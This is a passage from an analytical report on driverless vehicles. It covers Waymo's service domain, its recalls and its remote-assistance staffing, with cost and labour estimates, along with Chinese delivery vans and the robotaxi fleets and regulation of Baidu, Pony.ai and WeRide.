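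On freeways outside California, the law did not change. Waymo withdrew from them by choice.

The system's capability is the hardest of the three to observe from outside. A cautious company would offer less than its cars can handle, and Waymo may well do that in most places. But it also sold freeway rides before its cars could reliably handle lane closures, so a published service area is weak evidence of what the cars can do inside it.

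### Snow, floods and school buses

Waymo said in October 2025, in *Creating an all-weather Driver*, that its system could already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but that it was still working on snow. Its newest vehicle, the Ojai, has sensors designed for winter. Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026, so the coming winter should give a much better idea of how often snow stops the service.

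Heavy rain has already limited where Waymo's cars can go. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The system detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but drove in anyway. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says it applied an interim remedy the same day, changing its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This restricted where and when the cars could drive but did not improve how they handled floods, and the final remedy was still in development.

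Waymo paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas in May after its cars entered flooded streets. It resumed driverless rides in San Antonio in September, following software updates that included better flood detection, and opened the service to everyone there on 14 October, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026).

The school-bus problem came from a feature meant to keep Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. After that, Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the system sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way, and the car drove off while children might still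 be crossing.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's school bus safety violations in October 2025, and Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. But schools kept reporting violations, and Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* gives totals of 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

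NHTSA has been investigating that fix since 6 November 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency, is conducting its own investigation, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation.

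### How Waymo opens a new city

In a new city, Waymo first maps the streets and adjusts its software to local lighting and traffic rules. Employees then spend months behind the wheel while the cars drive, and the company meets local officials and emergency services. Waymo next tests the cars with nobody at the wheel, then offers rides to employees and finally to the public. *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* describes this sequence in Detroit, where the cars arrived in November 2025 and driverless tests began about a year later. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Telemetry, expects a limited service by the end of 2026 and a general opening early in 2027.

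Waymo took about a year to launch its driverless service in Denver. In July, ten months into that work, *No-mo drivers* (Metzger, 2026) reported that driverless rides were weeks away, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported the public opening on 2 September. San Diego and Tampa opened the same day. The San Diego launch was slightly late, since Waymo had promised it for mid-2026.

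Waymo takes about a year to prepare each city, but it can prepare many at once. It took about five years to reach the five cities it served in November 2025, and by early September 2026 it served 14. eWeek reports that Waymo plans to serve more than 20 by the end of 2026, including London and Tokyo.

### Measuring how broad a domain is

The number of cities Waymo serves is the easiest measure of its reach to find, but one of the least informative. Denver, with 60 cars, counts the same as Los Angeles, which has more than 1,000 according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The number also did not change when Waymo left the freeways. Area in square miles is a better measure, but an empty industrial district counts the same as a busy centre of equal size, and road types still aren't included.

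The time it takes to launch in a new city gives some idea of how well the software handles unfamiliar streets. Software that could drive anywhere would need days rather than a year. But much of that year may go on permits, depots and staff, so a long launch does not prove that the software handles new streets badly.

The share of hours lost to weather would show interruptions in service that maps miss. If San Antonio's flood pause began in May with the others in Texas, the city lost about four months of service while remaining on most lists of Waymo's markets. An average can also mislead, because the same 5 percent of a year's hours could be lost in scattered showers, which are a nuisance, or in one long storm that stops every car in the city for more than two weeks.

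For the question of how much driving machines could take over, the most useful measure is the share of the country's vehicle miles that fall inside the domain. A rough estimate is possible with round numbers. Suppose that 15 million of the 340 million people in the United States live in Waymo's service areas, and that traffic there is about average for the population. Freeways carry roughly a third of American traffic, so without them:

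15 million ÷ 340 million ≈ 4.4 percent

4.4 percent × 2/3 ≈ 3 percent

The 15 million figure is a guess. Doubling it would give 6 percent, and halving it would give 1.5 percent. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo drives about 0.01 percent of that, based on FutureSearch's figure of 6 million miles a week. With enough cars and customers, Waymo could multiply its driving a few hundred times before it ran out of miles inside its present domain.

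Even this measure overstates how many trips the car can make, because the whole route must lie inside the domain. If one mile of a ten-mile trip is on a forbidden road, the trip counts as 90 percent covered, but the car cannot make it without a detour. The freeway pause probably explains part of the summer dip in Waymo's California rides, though its effect cannot be separated from other causes in Hubbard's data.

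### Whether many small domains add up to general driving ability

The speed of Waymo's recent launches is the best argument that its cars' driving skills carry over to new cities. Waymo could hardly have gone from five cities to 14 in ten months if it had to teach its cars each city from scratch. The same system now drives in Arizona's deserts, on San Francisco's hills and in Florida's rainstorms. When Waymo fixes a fault, it can update every car within weeks, whereas human drivers have to learn to avoid a mistake one at a time.

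Sceptics can point out that the failures occurred in several cities. Cars entered construction zones in Phoenix and then in the Bay Area, and in Denver they drove into active paving works. Another Denver car entered a farmers' market because it mistook a road-closure sign that someone had moved for the edge of the road. Adding a fifteenth city does little to solve problems already present in the other fourteen. Some of Waymo's remedies also keep cars away from difficult situations, which makes the service safer but does not enable the cars to handle more of them.

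Supporters could reasonably answer that people also drive into closed lanes and pass stopped school buses, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general driving ability. But most people understand what cones across a lane mean, even on a road they have never used.

On this evidence, Waymo's system adapts well to new places but much less well to unusual events. The disagreement is therefore about whether Waymo can fix its handling of those events one at a time. The school-bus and construction-zone fixes are discouraging because both problems continued after Waymo had updated every car, and an update had caused the school-bus fault in the first place. A falling rate of repeat errors per mile would be the best sign of progress. Freight operators should care more about that rate than about the number of cities Waymo serves, because a truck on a fixed route drives only one road but will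 still meet construction crews, storms and police on it.

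## The people who support driverless fleets

Companies publish much less about the remote assistants and ground staff who support driverless cars than about rides and miles. Most of the public information about the assistants comes from an inquiry that Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, opened in February 2026.

### The Markey inquiry

On 3 February, Markey wrote to seven companies: the robotaxi operators Waymo, Tesla and Zoox; Motional and May Mobility, which have smaller passenger fleets; Nuro, which develops a driving system for other firms' vehicles; and Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. He asked each company 14 questions about remote assistance, including how often people step in, where they work and how long signals take to reach them. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told him that some of Waymo's assistants work in the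 Philippines, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026).

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) compiles answers from seven companies, all of which refused to disclose how often their remote assistants step in. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued that the numbers could mislead because companies have no common way of measuring sessions. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and added that a raw count would reveal little about its software, because the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers.

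Waymo has a point about the raw count, but Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed the vehicle's plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, although it would leave out the requests that cars resolve by themselves.

Motional says that about 90 percent of its remote assistance sessions in 2022 dealt with unusual stationary obstacles, and that only about 6 percent do now. Its cars have probably become better at driving around such obstacles, but without the total number of sessions, nobody outside the company can tell whether they need help less often.

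| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way signal delay | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Advise | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (overseas) | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
| Tesla | Advise, nudge the car, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not given | Texas, California |
| Zoox | Advise | 333 ms at worst | United States |
| Motional | Advise | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | Nevada |
| May Mobility | Advise | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Michigan |
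| Nuro | Advise | 200 ms | United States |
| Aurora | Advise | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania |

Average delays range from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, which Markey's report takes as a sign that each company sets its own safety threshold. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. For Waymo, the extra tenth of a second to the Philippines probably matters little, since its assistants take several seconds to read and answer a request. Delay matters most when a person is driving remotely, and Tesla, whose staff may do so, gave no figure for its delay.

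Another criticism in the report is that about half of Waymo's assistants need only a Philippine driving licence. Waymo replied that it trains them on American road rules and leaves the hardest work, such as dealing with collisions and the police, to a team in the United States. On the day the report came out, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate and was preparing a bill on where assistants may work, how they must qualify and what companies must report.

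### How a car asks for help

Waymo's assistants respond to requests from cars rather than watching particular ones. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the arrangement to phoning a friend. A car might send a request because of an unusual road closure, a blocked lane or a traffic light that has gone dark. Some requests are unrelated to driving, such as checking whether the last passenger has left or whether the seats are clean.

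Waymo's system passes each request to an available agent who is certified for that kind of problem. The agent sees the car's camera images and sensor data, according to Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends the practice. Zoox's assistants can also see what the car intends to do next. Motional's assistants can see only outside the vehicle, because the company gives them no access to the cabin's cameras or microphones.

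Motional told Markey that when one of its cars finds unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area, the car stops and sends its assistant a description of the scene and a proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or propose another, such as changing lanes twice in a row to get past the blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if the path is clear. If the assistant cannot solve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

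In Waymo's example of the last check, an assistant suggested a route, but the car waited for the road to clear because it had noticed a cyclist about to cross that route. After each request, assistants return to a common pool and take the next one, often from a different car.

The companies stress that their vehicles can drive safely without this help. That is true in that a car can always stop, but it may need help to finish the journey. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that they may proceed and wait for the answer. In such cases a person decides whether the car proceeds, although the car does all the steering and braking.

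### Advice and remote driving

Aurora has built its trucks so that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate them remotely. A specialist can send a truck word of a closed road, much as a dispatcher would alert a human driver, and the truck's software plans the response. If no specialist answers, the truck pulls off the road by itself. Aurora presents the lack of remote control partly as protection against hackers, since an intruder could not drive the truck remotely either.

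Tesla's remote staff can do much more. They can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, lock and unlock its doors, restart its systems and change its destination. If everything else fails, they can drive it. They may take over only when the car is stopped or moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. SAE calls this remote driving. Tesla says it happens rarely and avoids having to wait for a first responder or a Tesla employee to come and move the car.

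Waymo has a more limited tool for moving a car that has stopped partly in a lane of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it reaches the shoulder. This is close to remote driving, but as of February 2026 Waymo had used the tool only in training.

A company that rules out remote driving needs more people on the ground. After a shooting in Austin, a police officer got into a Waymo and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

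### When the advice is wrong

Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. His report cites a counterexample that the National Transportation Safety Board investigated. A Waymo sent a request for help near a school bus that was picking up students. The assistant who responded gave incorrect information, and the car drove past while the bus's stop sign was out.

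The report does not answer its own questions about whether the assistant had an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. A licence could matter because American drivers learn the school-bus rule for their test, but the assistant may well have been in the United States.

The case also exposes a weakness in the companies' assurance that is unrelated to geography. A car can reject a route if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it is much harder for it to reject a wrong answer to a question it could not resolve itself. The car's final check therefore protects well against collisions but less well against breaking traffic rules, which depend on what a sign or signal means.

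### Agents per vehicle

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote-assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove more than 4 million miles a week. That is about 43 vehicles per remote-assistance agent on duty.

The company employs many more than 70 agents, because the service runs day and night. Waymo's typical shifts last nine hours and overlap slightly, so each post needs three people a day, or 21 shifts a week. If an agent works five shifts a week:

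21 shifts ÷ 5 shifts per person = 4.2 people per post

70 posts × 4.2 ≈ 294 people

Holidays, illness and retraining would raise this to perhaps 350 agents, so Waymo employed, directly or through contractors, about one agent for every nine or ten cars.

Hours per mile are a better guide to how much work the cars create:

70 agents × 168 hours = 11,760 agent-hours a week

11,760 hours ÷ 4 million miles ≈ 2.9 hours per 1,000 miles

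Waymo's average trip last year took about 16 minutes, and its California rides average about four miles, which gives a speed of roughly 15 mph. At that speed, a human driver would need 67 hours to cover 1,000 miles. Remote assistance therefore takes a little over 4 percent as much labour as driving the cars would.

These figures date from February. The fleet has since grown to 4,488 cars, the number in the November recall that Rivers reported, but Waymo has not published a newer count of agents. If 70 agents were still on duty, each would cover about 64 cars.

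### Assistance stops in California

California requires robotaxi companies to report some of the information they would not give Markey. According to Hubbard, Waymo's remote team helped its cars during 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026, or one stop every 206 miles. With roughly 2,100 cars in the state, that is a little under one such stop per car per day.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines a "stoppage event" as one in which a vehicle has stopped and cannot proceed without outside help, which can be remote advice or somebody coming to the vehicle. The stop must last at least 30 seconds to count in fleet totals and at least two minutes to be reported as an individual incident. The time is counted from when the vehicle stops, even if it first stopped for an ordinary reason such as a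 red light.

Hubbard does not say which minimum applies to his total. Either way, the total is smaller than the number of times a person helped, because it leaves out requests a car makes while moving and requests an agent answers quickly. It may also include stops the car would have managed alone. Waymo told the regulator that it often cannot be certain the help was necessary unless an expert reviews the stop.

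Waymo told Markey that software improvements had materially reduced requests per mile. The California rate, however, was the same in the second and third quarters. Both can be true, since stops are only a subset of requests and six months is a short period, but the public data do not yet confirm the improvement.

If the California rate held for the whole fleet in February, 4 million miles would have produced about 19,600 stops a week, or 1.7 for each hour an agent worked. Agents must therefore spend most of their time on shorter requests, cabin checks and crash calls, or waiting. Some waiting is unavoidable because requests come in bursts, and during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 they came faster than the agents could answer.

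### Depot and roadside work

Waymo told Markey that remote agents are a relatively small part of the staff supporting its fleet. Mechanics repair the cars, electricians maintain the chargers, and service specialists prepare the cars for passengers. Guards, facilities managers and supervisors run the depots. Many of these people work for partner companies. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a depot worker who has found human faeces on the back seat of a car.

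When a car gets stuck with a passenger inside, Waymo's support staff call the passenger through the car's speakers. If the car cannot continue, they send a roadside crew, who should arrive within a few minutes, according to Waymo's help pages. A crew member unlocks the doors from outside and gets into the driver's seat. After a crash, the US-based response team speaks to the police and the passengers, collects data for regulators and arranges towing.

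Waymo does not publish how many people work at its depots or the terms of its contracts with partner companies. There are also no public totals for the small errands that a company can pay gig workers to do, such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

In February, each car drove about 190 miles a day, so one car took about five and a quarter days to drive 1,000 miles. The rough estimate in the table combines Waymo's figures with guesses about how long the physical jobs take.

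| Work | Basis | Hours per 1,000 miles | Vehicles per worker on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Waymo's figures | 2.9 | 43 |
| Charging, cleaning, sensor care | Guess: 30 to 60 minutes per car per day | 2.6–5.3 | 24–48 |
| Repair | Guess: one full-time mechanic per 30 to 60 cars | 0.5–1 | 130–250 |
| Recovery and towing | 0.2 retrievals, at a guessed 30 minutes to 2 hours each | 0.1–0.4 | 300–1,300 |
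| Security, dispatch, supervision, passenger support | Guess | 1–3 | 40–130 |
| **Total** | | **about 7–13** | **about 10–18** |

The recovery figure is based on the San Francisco blackout, the only event for which the numbers of stops and manual retrievals are both public. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and crews retrieved cars by hand at least 63 times, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). That is about 4 percent of stops, but the share on an ordinary day could be quite different.

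The number of jobs provides another check on the total in the table. A thousand full-time workers put in 40,000 hours a week, or 10 hours per 1,000 miles at February's mileage. Waymo mentions "thousands of jobs" in its letter, which would mean at least 20 hours per 1,000 miles. But those jobs seem to include building depots and testing cars in cities where the service has not opened yet, so the phrase overstates the labour behind the existing service. The total in the table could still be too low.

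The support staff would work 7 to 13 hours, between a tenth and a fifth of the time human drivers would need to cover the same miles. The saving is slightly smaller than this suggests, because somebody has to clean and repair an ordinary taxi too. More than half of the estimated hours are physical work at the depot or the roadside. Waymo cannot move that work to the Philippines, and better driving software would reduce only some of it, such as recovering stuck cars.

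### Whether the cars are really autonomous

Sceptics took the Senate hearing as proof that the cars only appear to drive themselves. Sims originally wrote in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines* that the cars switch control to remote drivers in unusual situations. The site corrected this after Waymo explained that its agents give information and do not operate the controls. The staffing numbers support the correction, because at 15 mph about 1,600 Waymos would have been moving at any moment in February, too many for 70 people to drive.

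Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that supplying even one additional input can be enough to make someone a driver. He suggests that a Waymo may drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds when it asks for help, then return to Level 4.

Waymo answers that its system keeps control of the car throughout. Ryan McNamara, its head of operations and a former naval aviator, also rejects Markey's comparison of the assistants to aircraft dispatchers, because dispatchers follow a flight from beginning to end. Changing Lanes compares the assistants to air traffic controllers instead.

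Level 2 describes most requests for remote help poorly. A Level 2 driver watches the road continuously and can brake at any time, whereas a Waymo agent sees the scene for a few seconds and cannot brake the car. Koopman's argument is much more convincing in the school-bus case, where the assistant made a judgement that normally belongs to the driver and the car acted on it. How often that happens depends on how many of the assistants' answers change what a car does, a figure that Markey requested and all seven companies withheld.

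## Unmanned delivery vans and robotaxis in Chinese cities

Neolix, a Chinese maker of driverless delivery vans, claimed in October 2026 to have a fleet of more than 30,000, nearly seven times the size of Waymo's, according to Browning (2026) in *Driver shortages shape Neolix's autonomous push into overseas delivery markets*. The vans are metal boxes about half the size of an ordinary car, with no steering wheel or driver's seat. They carry parcels, groceries and medicines, so their work is much closer to freight than a robotaxi's.

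### Vans, orders and deliveries

Neolix's count roughly tripled in 13 months:

| Date | Vans deployed | Total distance driven |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | over 10,000 | |
| Early 2026 | over 16,000 | over 100 million km |
| June 2026 | 21,000 | over 170 million km |
| October 2026 | over 30,000 | over 260 million km |

The September 2025 figure comes from *Unmanned vehicle delivery expands across China*, by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Neolix gave the early-2026 figure when it announced its first 100 million kilometres, and the June figure comes from Neolix (2026). The totals cover more than 20 countries and regions, though most of the vans are probably in China.

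A count of deployed vans can include some that are broken, in storage or waiting for a permit. The distances give a rough idea of how hard the average van works. Between the June and October figures, about 120 days apart, the fleet averaged roughly 25,500 vans and drove 90 million kilometres:

90 million km ÷ 120 days ÷ 25,500 vans ≈ 29 km per van per day

At an average of 20 km/h, a van would cover 29 kilometres in an hour and a half and spend the rest of the day loading, waiting or parked. In February, each Waymo drove about ten times as far per day.

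But a van can be busy and still cover little distance. Wasson reports in *DHL transitions Zelostech autonomous vehicles to live Singapore hub ops* that driverless vans from Neolix's rival Zelos make 40 trips a day between buildings at a DHL site in Singapore but cover only 28 kilometres, about as far as the average Neolix van. Chinese parcel routes are probably longer than DHL's 700-metre trips, so some of Neolix's vans may well be underused, but distance alone cannot show how many.

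Counts of orders and deliveries are also hard to compare, and they are no substitute for counts of vehicles in use. Neolix (2026) reports that its on-demand service completed 1.5 million orders between its launch in mid-2025 and the end of March 2026. In Shenzhen, 432 vans completed 1.02 million deliveries in September 2025, or about 79 per van per day. The two figures probably use different units. A Neolix order hires a van for a trip from one point to another, much like a taxi, and its on-demand vans drove about 27 kilometres per order. A "delivery" in the Shenzhen figure is more likely to be one of many items in a van.

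City counts have similar problems. Neolix says it has permits in more than 300 Chinese cities and regions, and Xinhua counted more than 100 cities with public-road pilots in June 2025. But a city with one van counts the same as Qingdao, an eastern port where Neolix says it runs more than 1,200. Xinhua put Qingdao's total for all companies lower, at about 1,150, possibly because the two counts come from different months.

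Neolix's customers include SF Express, JD Logistics, China Post, ZTO Express and YTO Express, which are among China's largest parcel firms. It claims to have won nearly 70 percent of the autonomous delivery contracts that Chinese companies put out to tender, though its share of vans on the road may differ.

In January 2026, Cainiao, the logistics arm of Alibaba, agreed to invest in Zelos (known in China as Jiushi) and merge its own self-driving unit into it, according to Browning. Zelos also holds Singapore's only commercial licence for driverless vans, according to *Zelos Secures Singapore's First RoboVan Commercial Operating License* (Sia, 2026). Its customers are mainly postal and parcel companies, and factories and industrial parks. Vans in an industrial park work on a closed site, which is much easier than driving through a city, so a single total for such a company would combine two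 quite different achievements.

### One parcel, from sorting centre to front door

Unmanned delivery vans in China usually carry parcels between a distribution hub and a neighbourhood station. Workers at the hub load the van. A Neolix van in Qingdao holds up to a tonne in six cubic metres, has a range of 200 kilometres and can drive at up to 45 km/h on the public roads its permit covers. It plans its own route, stops at traffic lights and brakes for obstacles.

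At the station, someone unloads the parcels, and a courier carries each one to the door or the customer collects it. Meituan, a Chinese delivery platform best known for meals, similarly uses self-driving vehicles in Beijing to bring orders to relay points, and couriers take them the rest of the way.

Sometimes customers collect their orders from the van themselves, without a courier. Xinhua describes a Qingdao resident who scanned a code on the side of a van and took out her beer, sausage and roasted nuts. This removes the last paid worker from the trip, but the customer has to walk down to the street.

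The van therefore saves less labour than removing the driver suggests, because a driver can help to load and unload, whereas a driverless van needs somebody at both ends. At DHL's site, employees load up to three pallets, send the van off with a phone app and unload it on arrival. If the driver used to do some of this work, the company has to give it to someone else.

Driverless vans save the most labour where the drive is long and the load is small. In rural Xinjiang, in China's far west, vans often carry only two or three parcels to villages 60 kilometres away. At 45 km/h, the trip takes at least 80 minutes each way, while unloading three parcels takes a minute or two. A paid driver would make such a trip unprofitable. On a short urban run with a full van, handling takes up much more of the time.

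### Why vans were easier to multiply than cars

Low speed makes driving mistakes less dangerous. A vehicle's braking distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. With fairly firm braking of 5 metres per second squared, a van at 45 km/h stops in about 16 metres, while a car at 105 km/h, a typical American freeway speed, needs about 85 metres. Crash energy also grows with the square of speed, so for vehicles of the same weight, a crash at freeway speed would release more than five times as much energy. Some vans are slightly faster, such as the Zelos Z10, which can reach 55 km/h according to *ALS Launches Level 4 Autonomous, RoboVan; Starts Six-Month Trial At Cyberjaya* (2026).

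An empty cabin also makes it easier for a van to drive cautiously. The van can brake hard without hurting anyone inside, and if its software can't handle a situation, it can stop and wait without stranding a passenger. The maker can leave out seats, seat belts and controls. But a van can still hit a cyclist or block traffic when it stops, so cities still have reasons to restrict where vans may go.

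Fixed routes helped at the beginning, because a company that drives the same few roads every day can test them thoroughly before it removes the supervisor. They explain less of the recent growth. In 2025, Neolix introduced software that does not need detailed premade maps, and its on-demand vans go wherever a customer sends them within the service area. This is harder than driving a fixed route but still easier than driving passengers at high speed.

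Price matters at least as much as any of this. In 2025, Neolix said it could make a van for less than RMB100,000 (about €13,400), down from an estimated RMB300,000 to RMB500,000 in 2021. Customers of its on-demand service pay by use instead of buying a van.

Some rough arithmetic shows how quickly a cheap van could pay for itself. The 432 vans in Shenzhen brought in 8.7 million yuan in September 2025:

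8.7 million yuan ÷ 432 vans ÷ 30 days ≈ 670 yuan per van per day

100,000 yuan ÷ 670 yuan per day ≈ 150 days

This leaves out electricity, repairs, remote staff and the people who load the vans, so the true payback time is longer. The figures for on-demand delivery in Qingdao are much less encouraging. The service has peaked at about 6,500 orders a day, or a little over five for each of Neolix's 1,200 vans there. Xinhua gives a price of 9.9 yuan for trips of up to 30 kilometres. If every order cost that much, a van would earn about 54 yuan on the busiest day, and at that rate it would take five years to cover its production cost. Many of the Qingdao vans probably work for parcel firms instead, and larger orders may cost more, but contracts with parcel firms still look like the sounder business.

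A manager at the parcel company Yunda says the vans cut operating costs by nearly half. Neolix also claims savings of about 50 percent in many cases, and Wasson reports that the vans cost roughly half as much as diesel trucks at DHL's site. These claims come from a seller and from customers who had already chosen the vans, so they may leave out routes where the vans saved less. Savings of this size are still plausible because the driver's pay is a large part of the cost of running a small van. Will Zhao, Neolix's executive president, also told Browning that labour matters more here than technology.

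### Robotaxis: Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide

The Chinese companies Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run most of the country's better-known robotaxi services. Baidu is an internet company whose service is called Apollo Go, while Pony.ai and WeRide specialize in self-driving technology. Each company publishes a different mix of figures.

| Company | Robotaxis worldwide | Latest ride figure | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
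| Apollo Go | Not in third-quarter results | Over 250,000 a week, autumn 2025 | 30 cities, October 2026 |
| Pony.ai | 2,768, September 2026 | Not in third-quarter coverage | Target of 20 cities by end of 2026 |
| WeRide | About 1,300, April 2026 | Over 17 per vehicle per day, early 2026 | About 1,000 of the cars in China |

The weekly figure for Apollo Go comes from Baidu and Uber, which also gave a total of 17 million rides by 31 October 2025. Baidu (2026) gave neither a ride total nor a fleet size in its results for the third quarter of 2026. It reported that driverless rides in Shenzhen had risen by about 170 percent in a quarter and that its fleet in Dubai had doubled, but readers can infer little about the service's size without the starting numbers.

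Baidu did report distance for the third quarter of 2026, about 34 million kilometres, which allows a rough estimate of rides. By autumn 2025, Apollo Go had driven 240 million kilometres and given 17 million rides, or one ride for every 14 kilometres. At that ratio, it would have given about 2.4 million rides in the quarter. If it kept up 250,000 rides a week, the total would be about 3.3 million. The ratio behind the lower estimate includes kilometres from years of testing, so the true number is probably between the two.

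Both numbers are smaller than the 4.08 million rides that Waymo gave in California alone that quarter. Apollo Go also covered less distance, at 34 million kilometres (about 21 million miles), compared with 33.3 million miles for Waymo's cars in California. Apollo Go's quarter was weaker than usual because its service in Wuhan, in central China, was suspended for part of it, but its weekly average over the preceding year was only slightly higher, at about 2.9 million kilometres.

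The share of Baidu's driving done with nobody at the wheel has increased. In August 2026, Baidu (2026) reported over 240 million fully driverless kilometres out of 350 million, or about 69 percent. That cumulative share understates the current one because it includes years of driving with safety drivers. About ten months earlier, the totals were 140 million out of 240 million. Of the 110 million kilometres added in between, about 100 million, or roughly nine in ten, were fully driverless. Baidu rounds all these totals, so this last share could be off by several percentage points.

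Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to *小馬智行第三季業績 股東應佔虧損按年跌14%* in the Hong Kong newspaper am730. It would have to add more than 700 in three months to reach its year-end target of 3,500. Its service area in Guangzhou now covers more than 1,000 square kilometres. Its robotaxi revenue, which includes vehicles delivered to partners as well as fares, rose 165 percent to $17.8 million in the third quarter. Fares alone rose by nearly 400 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* (2026). Pony.ai earned $18 million from its self-driving trucks, slightly more than from its robotaxis.

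WeRide reported having nearly 750 robotaxis in October 2025 (*Global Expansion Accelerates*, 2025) and about 1,300 six months later (*WRD 3.0 Becomes China’s First Four-Time Urban Intelligent Driving Champion*, 2026). If all 1,000 of its cars in China had averaged 17 rides a day, close to Waymo's recent average, WeRide would have given about 120,000 rides a week there. The real figure for early 2026 must have been lower, because the fleet was still growing and some cars were probably only testing. WeRide's trips had earlier grown fourfold in Guangzhou and more than eightfold in Beijing within a quarter, but it was offering promotional discounts at the time, so this growth is weak evidence of demand at full price.

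WeRide runs fully driverless commercial services in one district of Guangzhou and in a demonstration zone in Beijing, each covering more than 150 square kilometres. Its fleet totals do not count these cars separately. A total for China could therefore include cars with a safety driver, whereas Waymo's paying passengers ride with nobody at the wheel.

The companies' services abroad range from tests to ordinary paid rides. Apollo Go has offered paid rides with nobody at the wheel in Dubai since March 2026, and through the Uber app since August. It was still testing in London in October. WeRide has a permit for driverless commercial service in Abu Dhabi and carries the public in Punggol, a district of Singapore. Pony.ai began service in Zagreb, Croatia, in April but did not start driverless test rides, with invited passengers, until September. Pony.ai gave several thousand rides there in almost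 seven months, fewer than Waymo gives in a few hours. Apollo Go's count of 30 cities includes places where it is only testing, so it is not comparable with the number of cities where Waymo sells rides.

### City permits and national rules

Chinese robotaxi companies need permits from city governments, and national ministries can tell the cities to stop issuing them. In April 2026, China suspended new permits after more than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped on the streets of Wuhan, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could not add robotaxis, start new tests or enter new cities, though Pony.ai and WeRide kept their existing services running. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters said in *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* that it could not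 immediately verify the report.

China gradually resumed issuing permits after a safety review ended in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to another company, Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen, where the local government had amended its rules to explore opening the whole city to robotaxis. In Wuhan, residents saw Apollo Go cars on the road from early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August, passengers could book the cars in three districts, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

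A robotaxi fleet in China can stop growing for months for reasons unrelated to demand or its own software. Pony.ai and WeRide did not cause the Wuhan stoppage, but they lost the chance to expand. When regulators issue permits again, a company may be able to add many cars at once, which would make its progress look faster than it is.

Neolix's total kept growing, from 16,000 vans in early 2026 to 21,000 by the end of June, a period that includes most of the freeze. Perhaps cities did not apply the freeze to vans, or Neolix already held enough permits. National policy has also become more favourable. In July, the transport ministry said it would consider pilots for standardised use of delivery vans, and in August it joined the government's main planning agency in calling for their commercial deployment (Sia, 2026, *Neolix Raises Nearly $400 Million to Accelerate Global Expansion and Commercial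 Deployment*). In September, nine government departments backed further pilots of "functional unmanned vehicles".

A mandatory national safety standard for automated driving will take effect on 1 July 2027. It applies to passenger vehicles (category M) and goods vehicles (category N), according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Whether it also applies to small delivery vans may depend on how regulators classify them, as ordinary goods vehicles or as functional unmanned vehicles. If they count as goods vehicles, makers may face higher costs, and the vans could lose some of their price advantage.

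### Taxi drivers and couriers

Wuhan residents protested against Apollo Go in 2024 because they feared that taxi drivers would lose their jobs. Regulators froze approvals late that year to calm the public and resumed them in early 2025. This fear was reasonable, since a robotaxi does all of a taxi driver's work on each trip.

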